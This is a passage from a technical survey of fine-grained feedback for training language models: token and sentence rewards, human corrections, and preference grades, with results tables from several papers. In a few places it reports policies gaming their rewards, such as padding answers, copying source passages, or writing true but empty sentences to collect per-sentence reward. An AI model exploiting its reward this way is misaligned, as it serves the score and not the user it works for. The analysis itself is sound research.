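The relevance model reads the question and the answer, and gives each sub-sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. The factuality model does the same for sentences and also reads the passages. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single number. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives each score at the last token of the stretch it applies to. The reward at token $t$ is

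$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $R_k$ is one of the $K$ reward models, $w_k$ is its weight, $L_k$ is the number of segments it scores, and $T_j^k$ is the position where segment $j$ ends. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. The last term is the KL penalty, applied at each token.

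Wu and colleagues used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Suppose a model answers the Suez question in three sentences, the passages support the last two, and the completeness model gives the answer a score of −0.4. The rewards, without the KL penalty, are as follows.

| Sentence | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward at its end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
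| The Suez Canal opened in 1859. | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| It links the Mediterranean and the Red Sea. | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.8 |
| The Panama Canal opened in 1914. | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.12 | +0.08 |

In ordinary RLHF, the policy would receive one number after "1914", perhaps −0.35, with no indication of which sentence earned it.

The three rewards add up to 0.68, even though the answer gets the date wrong. A single sentence with the right date would earn 0.8 plus its completeness score, and two more harmless sentences about Suez would raise the wrong answer's total to 2.28. Because the method adds rewards instead of averaging them, it can favor longer answers, and only the relevance model limits this. Even a comma creates another sub-sentence, which adds 0.3 if the relevance model rates it acceptable.

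The timing of a reward matters because of how the training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), assigns credit. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward is still to come. If the reward turns out higher than predicted, PPO makes the preceding tokens more likely, with less effect on tokens further back. Wu and colleagues set this effect to shrink by 5% per token for Fine-Grained RLHF, so 36% of it remains twenty tokens back but only 5% sixty tokens back. For preference RLHF they chose 1% per token, which leaves 55% sixty tokens back. A reward at the end can therefore affect the first sentence, but it also affects sentences that contain no error. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this backward spread of the final reward as a reason why one score per answer works as well as it does.

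### How accurate the reward models were

The relevance and factuality models detected errors about equally well, with F1 scores of 68.5 and 67.5. The factuality model had higher accuracy, classifying 77.8% of sentences correctly, while the relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly. But accuracy, unlike F1 for detecting errors, rewards always predicting "no error". If the test data had the same mix of labels as the training data, that guess would be right 68% of the time for factuality and 52% for relevance.

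The completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, and the ordinary preference model in 57.2%. Guessing would give 50% for both. Wu and colleagues take the gap as support for their view that overall quality is more ambiguous than a specific fault. But a program built the completeness pairs, without human choices, by checking how well each answer covered the passage sentences behind a rater's corrected version. Labels that follow one rule contain no differences of taste and few slips, so they should be easier for a model to predict.

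*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), which reused QA-Feedback, found that more accurate reward models don't always produce better policies. Razin and colleagues found much the same.

### What training changed

After training, the factuality model predicted that 81.6% of the fine-grained policy's sentences were free of errors, compared with 78.1% for preference RLHF and 74.9% for the starting model. The fine-grained policy was trained on that model's scores, so this measure favors it. But human raters, who checked answers to 200 questions, also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in its answers than in preference RLHF's. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Compared with the starting model, preference RLHF also made fewer factual errors, but it produced more irrelevant or repetitive text.

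Overall preferences were much closer. Raters preferred the fine-grained answer 30.5% of the time and the other answer 24.5% of the time, and called 45% ties. A gap at least as large as this one, 61 wins to 49, would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that finer feedback reduced errors than that people liked the answers more. But the other policy was trained directly on overall preferences, so matching it on that measure is a respectable result.

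### Rewards that compete

The three reward models conflict with each other. During training, the relevance reward rose quickly for about 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward did the opposite. Wu and colleagues removed one model at a time to see how each one affected the policy. The table gives the share of sub-sentences and sentences that the reward models predicted to be error-free, and the completeness score.

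| Reward models used | Relevant | Factual | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance model | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No factuality model | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness model | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

When trained without the relevance model, the policy copied large parts of the passages into its answers. Its completeness score was very high, but the relevance model marked about three-quarters of its sub-sentences as faulty. When trained without the factuality model, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages, and made things up. Each reward is easy to exploit alone, but when they are combined, exploiting one lowers the score on another.

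The right choice of weights is partly a matter of taste. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 increased the average answer length from 75 to 110 and the share of sentences predicted to be factual from 76% to 86%, but reduced the share of relevant text from 64% to 43%. A developer could adjust the weights to serve people who want more or less detail, which a single preference score doesn't allow. The relevance labels also involve taste. In a sample of 20 sub-sentences on which the relevance model and the raters disagreed, all 20 contained background information that one reader might want and another might not.

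### Finer labels or denser rewards

Compared with preference RLHF, the fine-grained policy in the question-answering experiment had different labels, three reward models instead of one, and rewards throughout the answer. The researchers don't report testing the timing of the rewards alone, which would have required adding up the same three scores and giving the policy the total at the end.

Their second experiment does come close to isolating the effect of the reward's timing. GPT-2 Large, another model of under a billion parameters, continued prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, and the rewards were based on toxicity scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector. One version of the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused.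 If toxicity goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.6, then 0.5, the three rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. They add up to −0.5, the negative of the final toxicity, so the two versions' total rewards differ only by a constant 1.

Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations per prompt, took the highest toxicity score for each prompt, and averaged these scores across prompts. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward, and 0.081 with the sentence rewards, which also produced more fluent text. However, they tuned each version separately and, to make the two similarly fluent, used a KL penalty of 0.3 for the single reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. The larger penalty would have held the single-reward policy closer to its starting point. The sentence rewards probably still explain much of the improvement, although the texts were at most 48 tokens long and Perspective supplied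 both the reward and the final score.

Several later methods also make rewards denser without collecting new labels. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) scores each sentence by how much the reward model's output changes from the start of the sentence to the end, and learns this from ordinary preference pairs. It beat a model that scores whole responses by 2.7% on RewardBench. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, also learn from ordinary pairs, but score short stretches of text that make sense as a unit, because they consider single tokens too small to judge. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) divides one overall score among the parts of a text.

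These methods may help a policy learn faster, but they can't correct a bias that raters share. If most raters prefer the paragraph that dates the canal to 1859, the model has to credit some part of that paragraph for the preference, and it may well credit the sentence with the date.

### The same fact-checks, rewarded in different ways

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, come closer to the missing test, using the current open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. A language model extracts the factual claims from an answer and checks each one against reference documents. The researchers used this same checker to produce different rewards. One gives the whole answer an all-or-nothing score, another gives the whole answer a score based on the share of claims that are correct, and their own method, BALTO, rewards and penalizes individual tokens.

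BALTO looks for the shortest stretch of text that makes a claim wrong. If the documents contradict only the figure in "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", it penalizes only "11.4%". Each wrong token gets −1. The tokens of supported claims split a reward equal in size to the total penalty, so with 3 wrong tokens and 60 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.05. All other tokens get zero. In an answer with no errors, every token gets zero, which removes the incentive to add safe but pointless claims.

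The table shows the Q-Score, which multiplies the share of answers without hallucinations by a measure of how much information they keep relative to the untrained model's answers. ConFiQA tests questions with conflicting evidence, RAGTruth covers document-based tasks, and FinLLM-Eval covers finance.

| Reward | ConFiQA, 8B | RAGTruth, 8B | FinLLM-Eval, 8B | ConFiQA, 4B | RAGTruth, 4B | FinLLM-Eval, 4B |
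|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.2 | 40.4 | 34.6 | 80.3 | 62.2 | 57.1 |
| All-or-nothing | 86.8 | 49.9 | 35.3 | 94.2 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Share of correct claims | 90.0 | 67.9 | 46.9 | 81.7 | 47.4 | 34.1 |
| BALTO | 93.8 | 70.0 | 53.6 | 95.2 | 53.3 | 37.3 |

Rewarding the share of correct claims, instead of all-or-nothing, makes the judgment finer without changing when the policy receives it. On RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, this change added 12 to 28 points, and moving the reward to individual tokens added another 2 to 7. On ConFiQA, the token rewards mattered more, especially for the smaller model. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, usually preferred BALTO's answers to those from the share-of-claims reward. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter model on finance, where BALTO lost 57.7% of the comparisons.

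The advantage of dense rewards depended on marking the right tokens and balancing the rewards. Penalizing the whole claim instead of the few wrong tokens lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on FinLLM-Eval from 53.6 to 38.6, below the 46.9 it reached with a single score per answer. Dropping the positive rewards, or fixing them at a constant value, also gave worse results than that single score on all three datasets.

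For the smaller model, every trained version had a lower Q-Score than the untrained one on two of the three datasets. Its answers became more accurate but lost so much information that the Q-Score, which is the product of the two measures, fell.

The all-or-nothing reward performed poorly, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that their Binary RAR did better than a graded score. The KL penalty may explain the difference, since it kept Binary RAR's answers from becoming too short, and the training objective in *BALTO* has no such term. Binary RAR also checks each answer in one pass, which is two to four times as fast as checking it claim by claim.

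### Sentence and span labels on newer models

Developers who use DPO have no separate reward to divide up, but they can choose which sentences the loss covers. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, do this for Llama-3.1-8B. A model trained to detect hallucinations labels every sentence, and the answer with the larger share of correct sentences becomes the preferred one. Ordinary DPO would then make the whole preferred answer more likely, including its false sentences, and the whole rejected answer less likely, including its true ones. Mask-DPO counts only the correct sentences of the preferred answer $y_w$ and the incorrect sentences of the rejected answer $y_l$:

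$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{s\,\in\,y_w,\ \text{correct}}\log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)}-\beta\sum_{s\,\in\,y_l,\ \text{incorrect}}\log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)}\right)\right]$$

Each $\pi(s)$ is the probability of sentence $s$ given the prompt and the sentences before it.

The researchers trained the same model with and without the mask, so the comparison shows what sentence labels add to whole-answer labels. As scored by the labeling model, the share of correct sentences rose from 68.4% without the mask to 77.5% with it. On FactScore, a separate measure of factual accuracy, the gain was much smaller, from 23.4% to 25.6%. The first gain probably overstates the benefit, because the policy was trained on the labeling model's labels. On biographies, which the training data did not cover, Mask-DPO raised FactScore accuracy from 30.3% to 39.4%, but its answers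 also contained fewer facts. The average number of wrong facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2, and the number of correct ones fell from 16.8 to 12.2.

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers more than factual errors. GPT-4o writes a critique of an answer and marks the good and poor stretches that the critique mentions. An 8-billion-parameter reward model learns to produce the critique and the marks. The policy then gets +1 for each token in a good stretch, −1 for each token in a poor one, and 0 elsewhere. The table compares this method with ordinary PPO, which uses one score per answer. ROUGE-L measures overlap with human-written summaries, and the code figure is the percentage of programming problems solved on the first attempt.

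| Task | One score per answer | Marks without prior reasoning | Marks with prior reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Code | 62.5 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| General questions (AlpacaEval 2) | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |

The full method beat the single score on every task. But when GPT-4o marked stretches of text without first reasoning about the answer, the policy did worse on code and general questions than it did with a single score. Labeling about 70% of tokens instead of about 30% lowered ROUGE-L to 0.196, no better than before reinforcement learning, because many of the labels were on words that had nothing to do with quality.

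People can also mark passages in the output of newer models without much extra work. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to mark what they liked and disliked in pairs of long answers from Llama-3.1-8B, give reasons, and pick the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than picking the better answer alone. The researchers then had the model rewrite the disliked passages and trained it on the results. Human judges rated this model above one trained on the annotators' choices of the better answer. This suggests that the marks provide useful information, but it isn't evidence for dense rewards, which the method doesn't use.

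All of these newer policies are much larger than T5-large and GPT-2 Large, and the advantage has mostly persisted at the larger sizes. But they have only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so these results are limited evidence about the largest current models.

### Mistakes in the marks

Detailed labels can be wrong too. CH-Wang and colleagues found moderate agreement on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47) but almost none on the exact passages to mark. They don't regard this as conflict, because they hadn't asked annotators to mark every fault, and one annotator might well have accepted another's marks. In such data, an unmarked sentence may be good, or the annotator may have stopped marking. Wu and colleagues asked raters to mark every error and treated unmarked text as correct, so each error a rater missed became a wrong label.

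False alarms seem to do more harm than missed errors. Li and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the labels used to train BALTO on FinLLM-Eval. Ignoring 20% of the hallucinated tokens lowered the Q-Score from 53.6 to 48.7, while marking 20% of the correct factual tokens as hallucinated lowered it to 33.2. The second test corrupts more labels, though, because hallucinated tokens make up under 3% of an average answer on this dataset. If an answer has 3 hallucinated tokens and 40 correct factual ones, the first test removes less than one mark on average, and the second adds 8 false marks to the 3 true ones.

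When people reviewed 90 examples, they agreed with only 81.3% of the claims that BALTO's checker had called hallucinated. The reward model in *Text2Grad* was less reliable on general questions. It found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor, and only 46% of the tokens it marked as poor were also marked by GPT-4o. Training still improved the policy, perhaps because most tokens received no reward and the errors partly canceled out.

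Researchers are trying to mark wrong passages better and at lower cost. *HARPO* (2026) trains a reward model on RAGTruth and measures how closely the passages the model flags overlap with those people marked. *Features as Rewards* (2026) has Gemini 2.5 Pro check factual statements by web search, then trains small classifiers to predict its verdicts from the internal activity of Gemma-3-12B. The classifiers use the activity of a frozen copy of Gemma, not the version being trained.

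Accurate marks don't rule out reward hacking. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gave small reasoning models +1 for each reasoning sentence that agreed with the source text and −1 for each one that didn't. The models began to write correct sentences that added nothing, so the researchers introduced a penalty based on comparing each sentence with the most similar earlier one.

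## Having people correct the wrong words

When a rater changes "1859" to "1869" instead of only marking it as wrong, the label also includes the right date. The original and edited answers then form a preference pair for DPO. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) collected such corrections for answers about pictures.

Muffin, an open vision-language model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model, generated answers to about 1,400 prompts. Raters compared each answer with the picture, rewrote the parts that didn't match it, and left the rest unchanged. The edited answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected parts. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Most of the others concerned actions or attributes such as color.

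### What separates two answers

Yu and colleagues divide the difference $Y$ between a preferred answer and a rejected one into three parts:

$$Y=Y_p+Y_s+Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the behavior people truly prefer, such as describing the picture accurately. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, or features that tend to appear in the preferred answers but played no part in the judgment, such as favorite words. $Y_n$ is linguistic variation, or different ways of expressing the same meaning. A model that learns $Y_s$ may hack its reward. $Y_n$ doesn't favor either answer, but it makes $Y_p$ harder to pick out, so the model needs more data. Nobody can measure the three parts separately, and the equation is only a way of thinking about the problem.

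In an invented example, a photograph shows a black dog asleep on a rug next to two chairs. The model first writes "A black cat sleeps on the rug beside three chairs," and then "In this cozy scene, a dog naps near a pair of chairs." A rater picks the second answer because it gets the animal and the number of chairs right. This accuracy is $Y_p$. The second answer also comments on the mood, which is $Y_s$ if many winning answers in the dataset do the same, and the model may then learn to call every room cozy. The change from "sleeps" to "naps" is $Y_n$.

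If the rater edits the first answer instead, the result is "A black dog sleeps on the rug beside two chairs." Only "dog" and "two" have changed, so the model can't learn from this pair that mood or phrasing made the edited answer better. The two answers also have the same length and tone, so a rater's preference for long or confident answers can have little effect on the label.

Some shallow bias can remain. If raters delete more false details than they replace, the preferred answers will be slightly shorter on average, and the model may learn to write shorter answers.

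### Giving the corrected words more weight

Ordinary DPO scores an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token counts equally. Yu and colleagues replace this sum with a weighted average, in a method they call dense direct preference optimization:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\right]$$

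Here $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $y_c$ is the set of corrected ones, and $N=|y_u|+\gamma|y_c|$ keeps length alone from changing an answer's score. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 5.

If each word of the dog sentence is one token, the sentence has ten tokens, two of them corrected, and $N$ is $8+5\times2$, or 18. Each unchanged token has a weight of 1/18 and each corrected token 5/18, so the two corrected tokens have 56% of the total weight instead of 20%. If training raises the log-probabilities of "dog" and "two" by 0.9 each and changes nothing else, the answer's score rises by $5\times1.8/18$, or 0.50. With equal weights, it would rise by 0.18. In the rejected answer, "cat" and "three" get the extra weight.

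However, comparing the original and corrected answers already focuses much of the training signal on the corrected words. The words "A black" come before the first correction, so they have the same probability in both answers and cancel out. Later words don't cancel exactly, because "sleeps" follows "dog" in one answer and "cat" in the other, but their probabilities are likely to differ much less than those of the corrected words.

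### Fewer false statements

People checked the trained model's answers to 146 prompts, a test the researchers call MHumanEval. The share of answers that mentioned a false object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. This is the 34.8% cut in hallucinations that the paper highlights, and it covers only objects. The share with a hallucination of any type fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a cut of about 26%.

The improvement was larger on Object HalBench, which compares the objects in a description with COCO's labels. The share of descriptions with a false object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. Effects on general quality were mixed. On LLaVA-Bench, the conversation score rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6.

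The researchers also tested whether models invent objects that usually belong in a scene, such as people on a street. Averaged over the four kinds of scene, RLHF-V's hallucination rate for common objects rose from 3.9% to 5.6% in scenes where people would expect them, an increase of 1.7 percentage points. The rate for LLaVA 1.5, the successor to LLaVA, rose 9.2 points, from 21.8% to 31.0%, and the rate for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, rose 5.0 points. Yu and colleagues take RLHF-V's smaller increase as evidence that corrections teach a model not to over-generalize. But RLHF-V's rate was low to begin with, and its relative increase of 43% was close to LLaVA 1.5's 42%. The corrections seem to have reduced hallucination in general, rather than specifically reducing the tendency to invent expected objects.

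### How much the corrections contributed

Besides using the corrections, the researchers fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of human answers to short questions about pictures. They also stopped cropping pictures at random during training, because a crop can remove an object that the text mentions. The table converts their percentages into the number of answers, out of 146, that contained each type of hallucination.

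| Training | Any type | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Muffin | 109 | 49 | 24 | 38 |
| VQAv2 only | 95 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Corrections with ordinary DPO | 84 | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| Corrections with dense DPO (full method) | 81 | 32 | 11 | 21 |
| Full method with random cropping | 87 | 27 | 20 | 21 |

The full method reduced the number of answers with a hallucination by 28. VQAv2 alone accounts for 14 of these, which lowers the rate to 65.1%. Corrections with ordinary DPO account for another 11, which lowers it to 57.5%, and the extra weight on corrected words accounts for the last 3, which lowers it to 55.5%. Each rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a difference of three answers is weak evidence that the weighting helps. With the weighting, there were also fewer position errors but more number errors. As the formulas are written, dense DPO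 divides by $N$ and ordinary DPO doesn't, so $\gamma$ isn't the only difference between them.

Most of the benefit of the raters' work therefore seems to come from the data, not the new loss. This is clearest for false objects. Training on VQAv2 did not reduce them, but training on the corrections reduced them by about a third with either version of DPO.

### Corrections against rankings

The obvious competitor to RLHF-V is LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues trained on 10,000 human comparisons. People found at least one hallucination in 72.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's MHumanEval answers, compared with 55.5% of RLHF-V's. But the two systems started from different models, and LLaVA-RLHF tends to write much longer answers, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. LLaVA-RLHF scored higher for complex reasoning on LLaVA-Bench, with 111.4 to RLHF-V's 91.6.

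In a fairer test, Yu and colleagues trained Muffin on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons about hallucination instead of the corrections. With about 200 corrections, Muffin matched the hallucination rate it reached with roughly ten times as many comparisons.

This doesn't show that one correction is generally as useful as ten rankings. Raters corrected answers written by Muffin but ranked answers written by a version of LLaVA, so only the corrections dealt with Muffin's own mistakes. When the researchers used their data and method on LLaVA instead, the share of its answers with a hallucination fell by only 5.9%.

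The researchers also objected to using GPT-4 to find hallucinations on MMHal-Bench, because the text it grades from leaves out much of the image. They had people check for hallucinations instead and used GPT-4 only to rate informativeness. People found hallucinations in 65.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers. Sun and colleagues, using GPT-4 as the grader, had reported 57% for their larger model.

The choice of grader doesn't change which system does better, though. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by much of the same team, used GPT-4 as the grader and got rates of 62.5% for LLaVA-RLHF and 51.0% for RLHF-V, compared with 65.6% and 52.1% from human graders. The later paper also reports that a person agreed with 85 of the 100 benchmark verdicts checked on pairs of answers.

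### What the rater has to know

Correcting an answer takes more knowledge than criticizing it. A rater looking at the photograph can see that the animal is a dog, but a rater who suspects that the Suez Canal didn't open in 1859 still has to find out when it did. If the rater guesses 1879, the pair trains the model to replace one false date with another, and dense DPO gives the new mistake five times the weight of the words around it.

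Missing an error probably does less harm. The false words then appear in both answers, where they mostly cancel.

Dividing the work is one way to make correction easier. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset of corrected text answers, some annotators wrote feedback on an answer and a separate group edited the answer to follow it. More than 7,000 people took part. Their work provided training data for one model that gives feedback and another that makes edits, so that the two can improve an answer before a user receives it.

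Developers could also learn from edits that people make anyway, such as when they revise a draft from a writing assistant. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats these edits as preferences, as examples to imitate and as a measure of how much editing a draft needed. However, people edit to suit their taste as well as to fix errors. Someone who cuts a paragraph may have found a mistake in it or may just want a shorter email.

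### When a stronger model makes the corrections

Human corrections are expensive, and a set collected for one model may suit another poorly, so many researchers have had models do the editing. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo revise text answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared the result with three other datasets built on the same 32,000 prompts. In two of these, a judge picked the better of two answers, which were written by Llama in one dataset and by other models in the other. In the third, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer, which counted as the preferred one.

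The revisions produced the best model of the four. Together with a new training loss, they improved Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a test of general ability, by 7.65%. The researchers credit the close match between the two answers in each pair. They also found that training on high-quality answers can make a model worse if the pairs differ in too many uncontrolled ways, the problem that $Y_s$ and $Y_n$ describe.

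But an original and its revision had only 43% of their tokens in common, compared with 39% for two separate answers from Llama. GPT-4 Turbo had instructions to improve clarity and engagement as well as correctness. In one example, it corrected a count of Paris restaurants from two to three and also added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A model trained on such pairs could learn to add similar remarks as well as to count correctly.

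### Corrections the model would not have written

Even an accurate correction can be hard for a model to learn from. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO can't teach a model an answer that its reference model would almost never generate, because the KL penalty becomes too large. *P²-DPO* (2026) makes a similar objection to corrections from people or stronger models.

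Strictly, the argument applies only as the answer's original probability approaches zero. The best policy weights each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so with $\beta$ at 0.1, a corrected answer whose reward is 2.07 higher becomes as likely as an original that began a billion times as likely.

DPO can widen the gap between two answers by making the rejected one less likely, without making the preferred one much more likely. Yang and colleagues tested this on 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. After ordinary DPO, the revised answers were hardly more likely than before.

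To fix this, they first fine-tune the model on the corrected answers and on reference answers to the same prompts. They then run DPO with the fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the reference model. The table gives the percentage of LLaVA 1.5's answers that contained hallucinations on Object HalBench and AMBER, a test with about 1,000 pictures.

| Training | AMBER, 7B | Object HalBench, 7B | AMBER, 13B | Object HalBench, 13B |
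|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.7 | 55.7 | 31.8 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 31.3 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 23.0 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 16.3 |

The combination works best, but the reason is less clear. For the smaller model on AMBER, each step alone lowers the rate by about 12 points and the two together lower it by 23, as we would expect if each step helped independently. The larger model's results better support the researchers' explanation, since DPO lowers its AMBER rate by about 4 points when applied to the original model and by nearly 9 when applied after fine-tuning.

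The method also gives more weight to sentences with worse errors, which makes it another test of the idea behind dense DPO. Without the weights, the smaller model's Object HalBench rate rose from 13.0% to 17.0%, and the larger model's from 16.3% to 18.3%. The AMBER rates rose by 1 to 2 points. These differences are modest, and the experiment also removed a second set of weights, for a part of the loss that encourages the model to use the picture.

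Training a model on text with more detail than it can see in an image can make it hallucinate more. In the original paper, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned RLHF-V on 1,200 detailed descriptions written by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of its answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above that of the original Muffin.

### Having the model correct itself

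In *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) keep the corrections in the model's style by having the model, LLaVA 1.5, rewrite its own answers. Two object detectors check whether each object in an answer is in the picture, and two larger vision-language models settle unclear cases and check attributes and relationships. LLaVA 1.5 then removes or replaces whatever they reject and adds missing details. The detectors and larger models check the new version too, and the researchers discard answers that still fail after several attempts.

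Training the 7-billion-parameter model on about 5,200 of these self-corrections reduced the share of its descriptions with a false object from 51.4% to 12.2%. Training it on the same number of corrections by GPT-4V reduced the share to 38.4%.

Style probably explains only part of this gap. Every self-correction had to pass the checkers, but the paper describes no such filter for the GPT-4V set. In the same paper, 29.0% of GPT-4V's descriptions contained a false object.

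The improvement also came with some declines. On AMBER, the share of a picture's objects included in the smaller model's descriptions fell from 50.5% to 40.8%, so the descriptions were more accurate partly because they covered less. The 13-billion-parameter model's score on MME, a test of general visual ability, fell from 1,528 to 1,364, and its score for reading text in pictures fell from 132.5 to 72.5. The smaller model's MME score rose slightly.

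### Choosing an answer instead of correcting one

*RLAIF-V* builds preference pairs without human corrections. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a second program splits each response into single claims and turns them into yes-or-no questions. An open vision-language model answers these questions from the picture, and the response with fewer rejected claims is preferred. Both responses come from the same model with the same settings, so differences in style should be mostly random. When people checked a sample of pairs, they judged the preferred response to be at least as good as the other in 96.7% of cases, compared with 66.7% when responses were not split into claims.

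The paper compares this method directly with the human corrections from RLHF-V, using the same prompts and LLaVA 1.5. The original model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 54.5%.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human correction | The answer the rater corrected | 28.5% |
| Human correction | LLaVA 1.5's own answer | 25.7% |
| LLaVA 1.5's own answer | LLaVA 1.5's own answer | 10.1% |

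The first two rows don't show that human corrections are inferior, because neither gives them a fair test. In the first row, the pairs differ only where the rater made a change, but the mistakes are other models' mistakes, since the released RLHF-V dataset contains answers from five models and LLaVA 1.5 is not one of them. In the second row, the rejected answers are LLaVA 1.5's own, but the preferred ones are edited versions of other models' answers. The two answers therefore differ in style throughout, and the main advantage of a correction is lost. The comparison lacks a test in which people correct LLaVA 1.5's own answers.

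With several rounds of training, *RLAIF-V* produced more accurate models than the human corrections had. A 12-billion-parameter model that checked its own claims hallucinated in 35.6% of its MHumanEval answers, compared with 52.7% before training, 45.9% for GPT-4V and 55.5% for RLHF-V. However, it started from a much better model than Muffin, and the makers of that model had already used the RLHF-V method in other versions of it.

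When people choose between two of a model's own answers, both may contain the same mistake, and the comparison then does nothing to correct it. Someone editing an answer can fix the mistake even if the model makes it every time.

*HII-DPO* (2026) uses closely matched pairs of answers in the model's own style. The model writes both answers, which begin with the same words and diverge at one sentence that is accurate in one answer and mentions an object that isn't in the picture in the other. In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, Nam and Jeong (2026) instead give the model a hint about what is in the picture while it writes the candidate answers, then train it without the hint. To produce the hint, an image generator draws pictures from the model's own descriptions, and a larger model lists the objects that keep appearing in both the drawings and the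 original picture.

They also compared their method, ViPSy, with earlier methods on the same two versions of LLaVA 1.5. The table shows the percentage of Object HalBench descriptions with a false object.

| Method | Source of the preferred answers | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 51.3 | 44.6 |
| HA-DPO | Corrections by GPT-4 | 39.0 | not given |
| HSA-DPO | Corrections by a 34-billion-parameter model | not given | 5.0 |
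| OPA-DPO (Yang and colleagues) | Corrections by GPT-4V, after fine-tuning | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| RLAIF-V | The model's own answers | 8.6 | not given |
| SENTINEL | The model's own text, checked by object detectors | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| ViPSy | The model's own answers, written with a hint | 4.0 | 2.6 |

The best results come from the model's own text, but two of the three correction methods are close behind. This test also leaves little room for improvement. If it uses the usual 300 pictures, 4.0% is 12 descriptions and 5.3% is 16. Results are also inconsistent across papers, since Yang and colleagues measured 13.0% for their own 7-billion-parameter model and 16.0% for RLAIF-V's.

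The methods differ more clearly on other tests. On CV-Bench, which measures general visual understanding, the original 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.9. RLAIF-V's version scored 42.4, OPA-DPO's 59.5 and ViPSy's 64.4.

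## Grading the preference and scoring separate qualities

Correcting a response takes time, and the rater has to know the right words. Raters can also add information to a plain choice without editing the responses. They can grade how much better the preferred response is, or score separate qualities such as correctness and length.

NVIDIA collected both preference grades and scores for separate qualities on the same responses. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters chose among six grades, from the first response being much better to the second being much better, with no option for a tie. Under the guidelines, "slightly better" is for responses that are equally correct and differ only in small ways or by taste. If only one is correct, the right grade is "much better". The grade therefore also gives some indication of why the rater preferred a response.

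In the Suez example, a rater who knows the date will probably mark "1869" as much better. A rater who doesn't know it, and assumes both answers are fine, will probably prefer the paragraph, but with a weaker grade. Giving strong grades more influence would then favor the rater who knows. But it would favor the wrong answer if a rater misremembers the date as 1859, because that rater will also choose "much better".

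### How a loss function can use the grade

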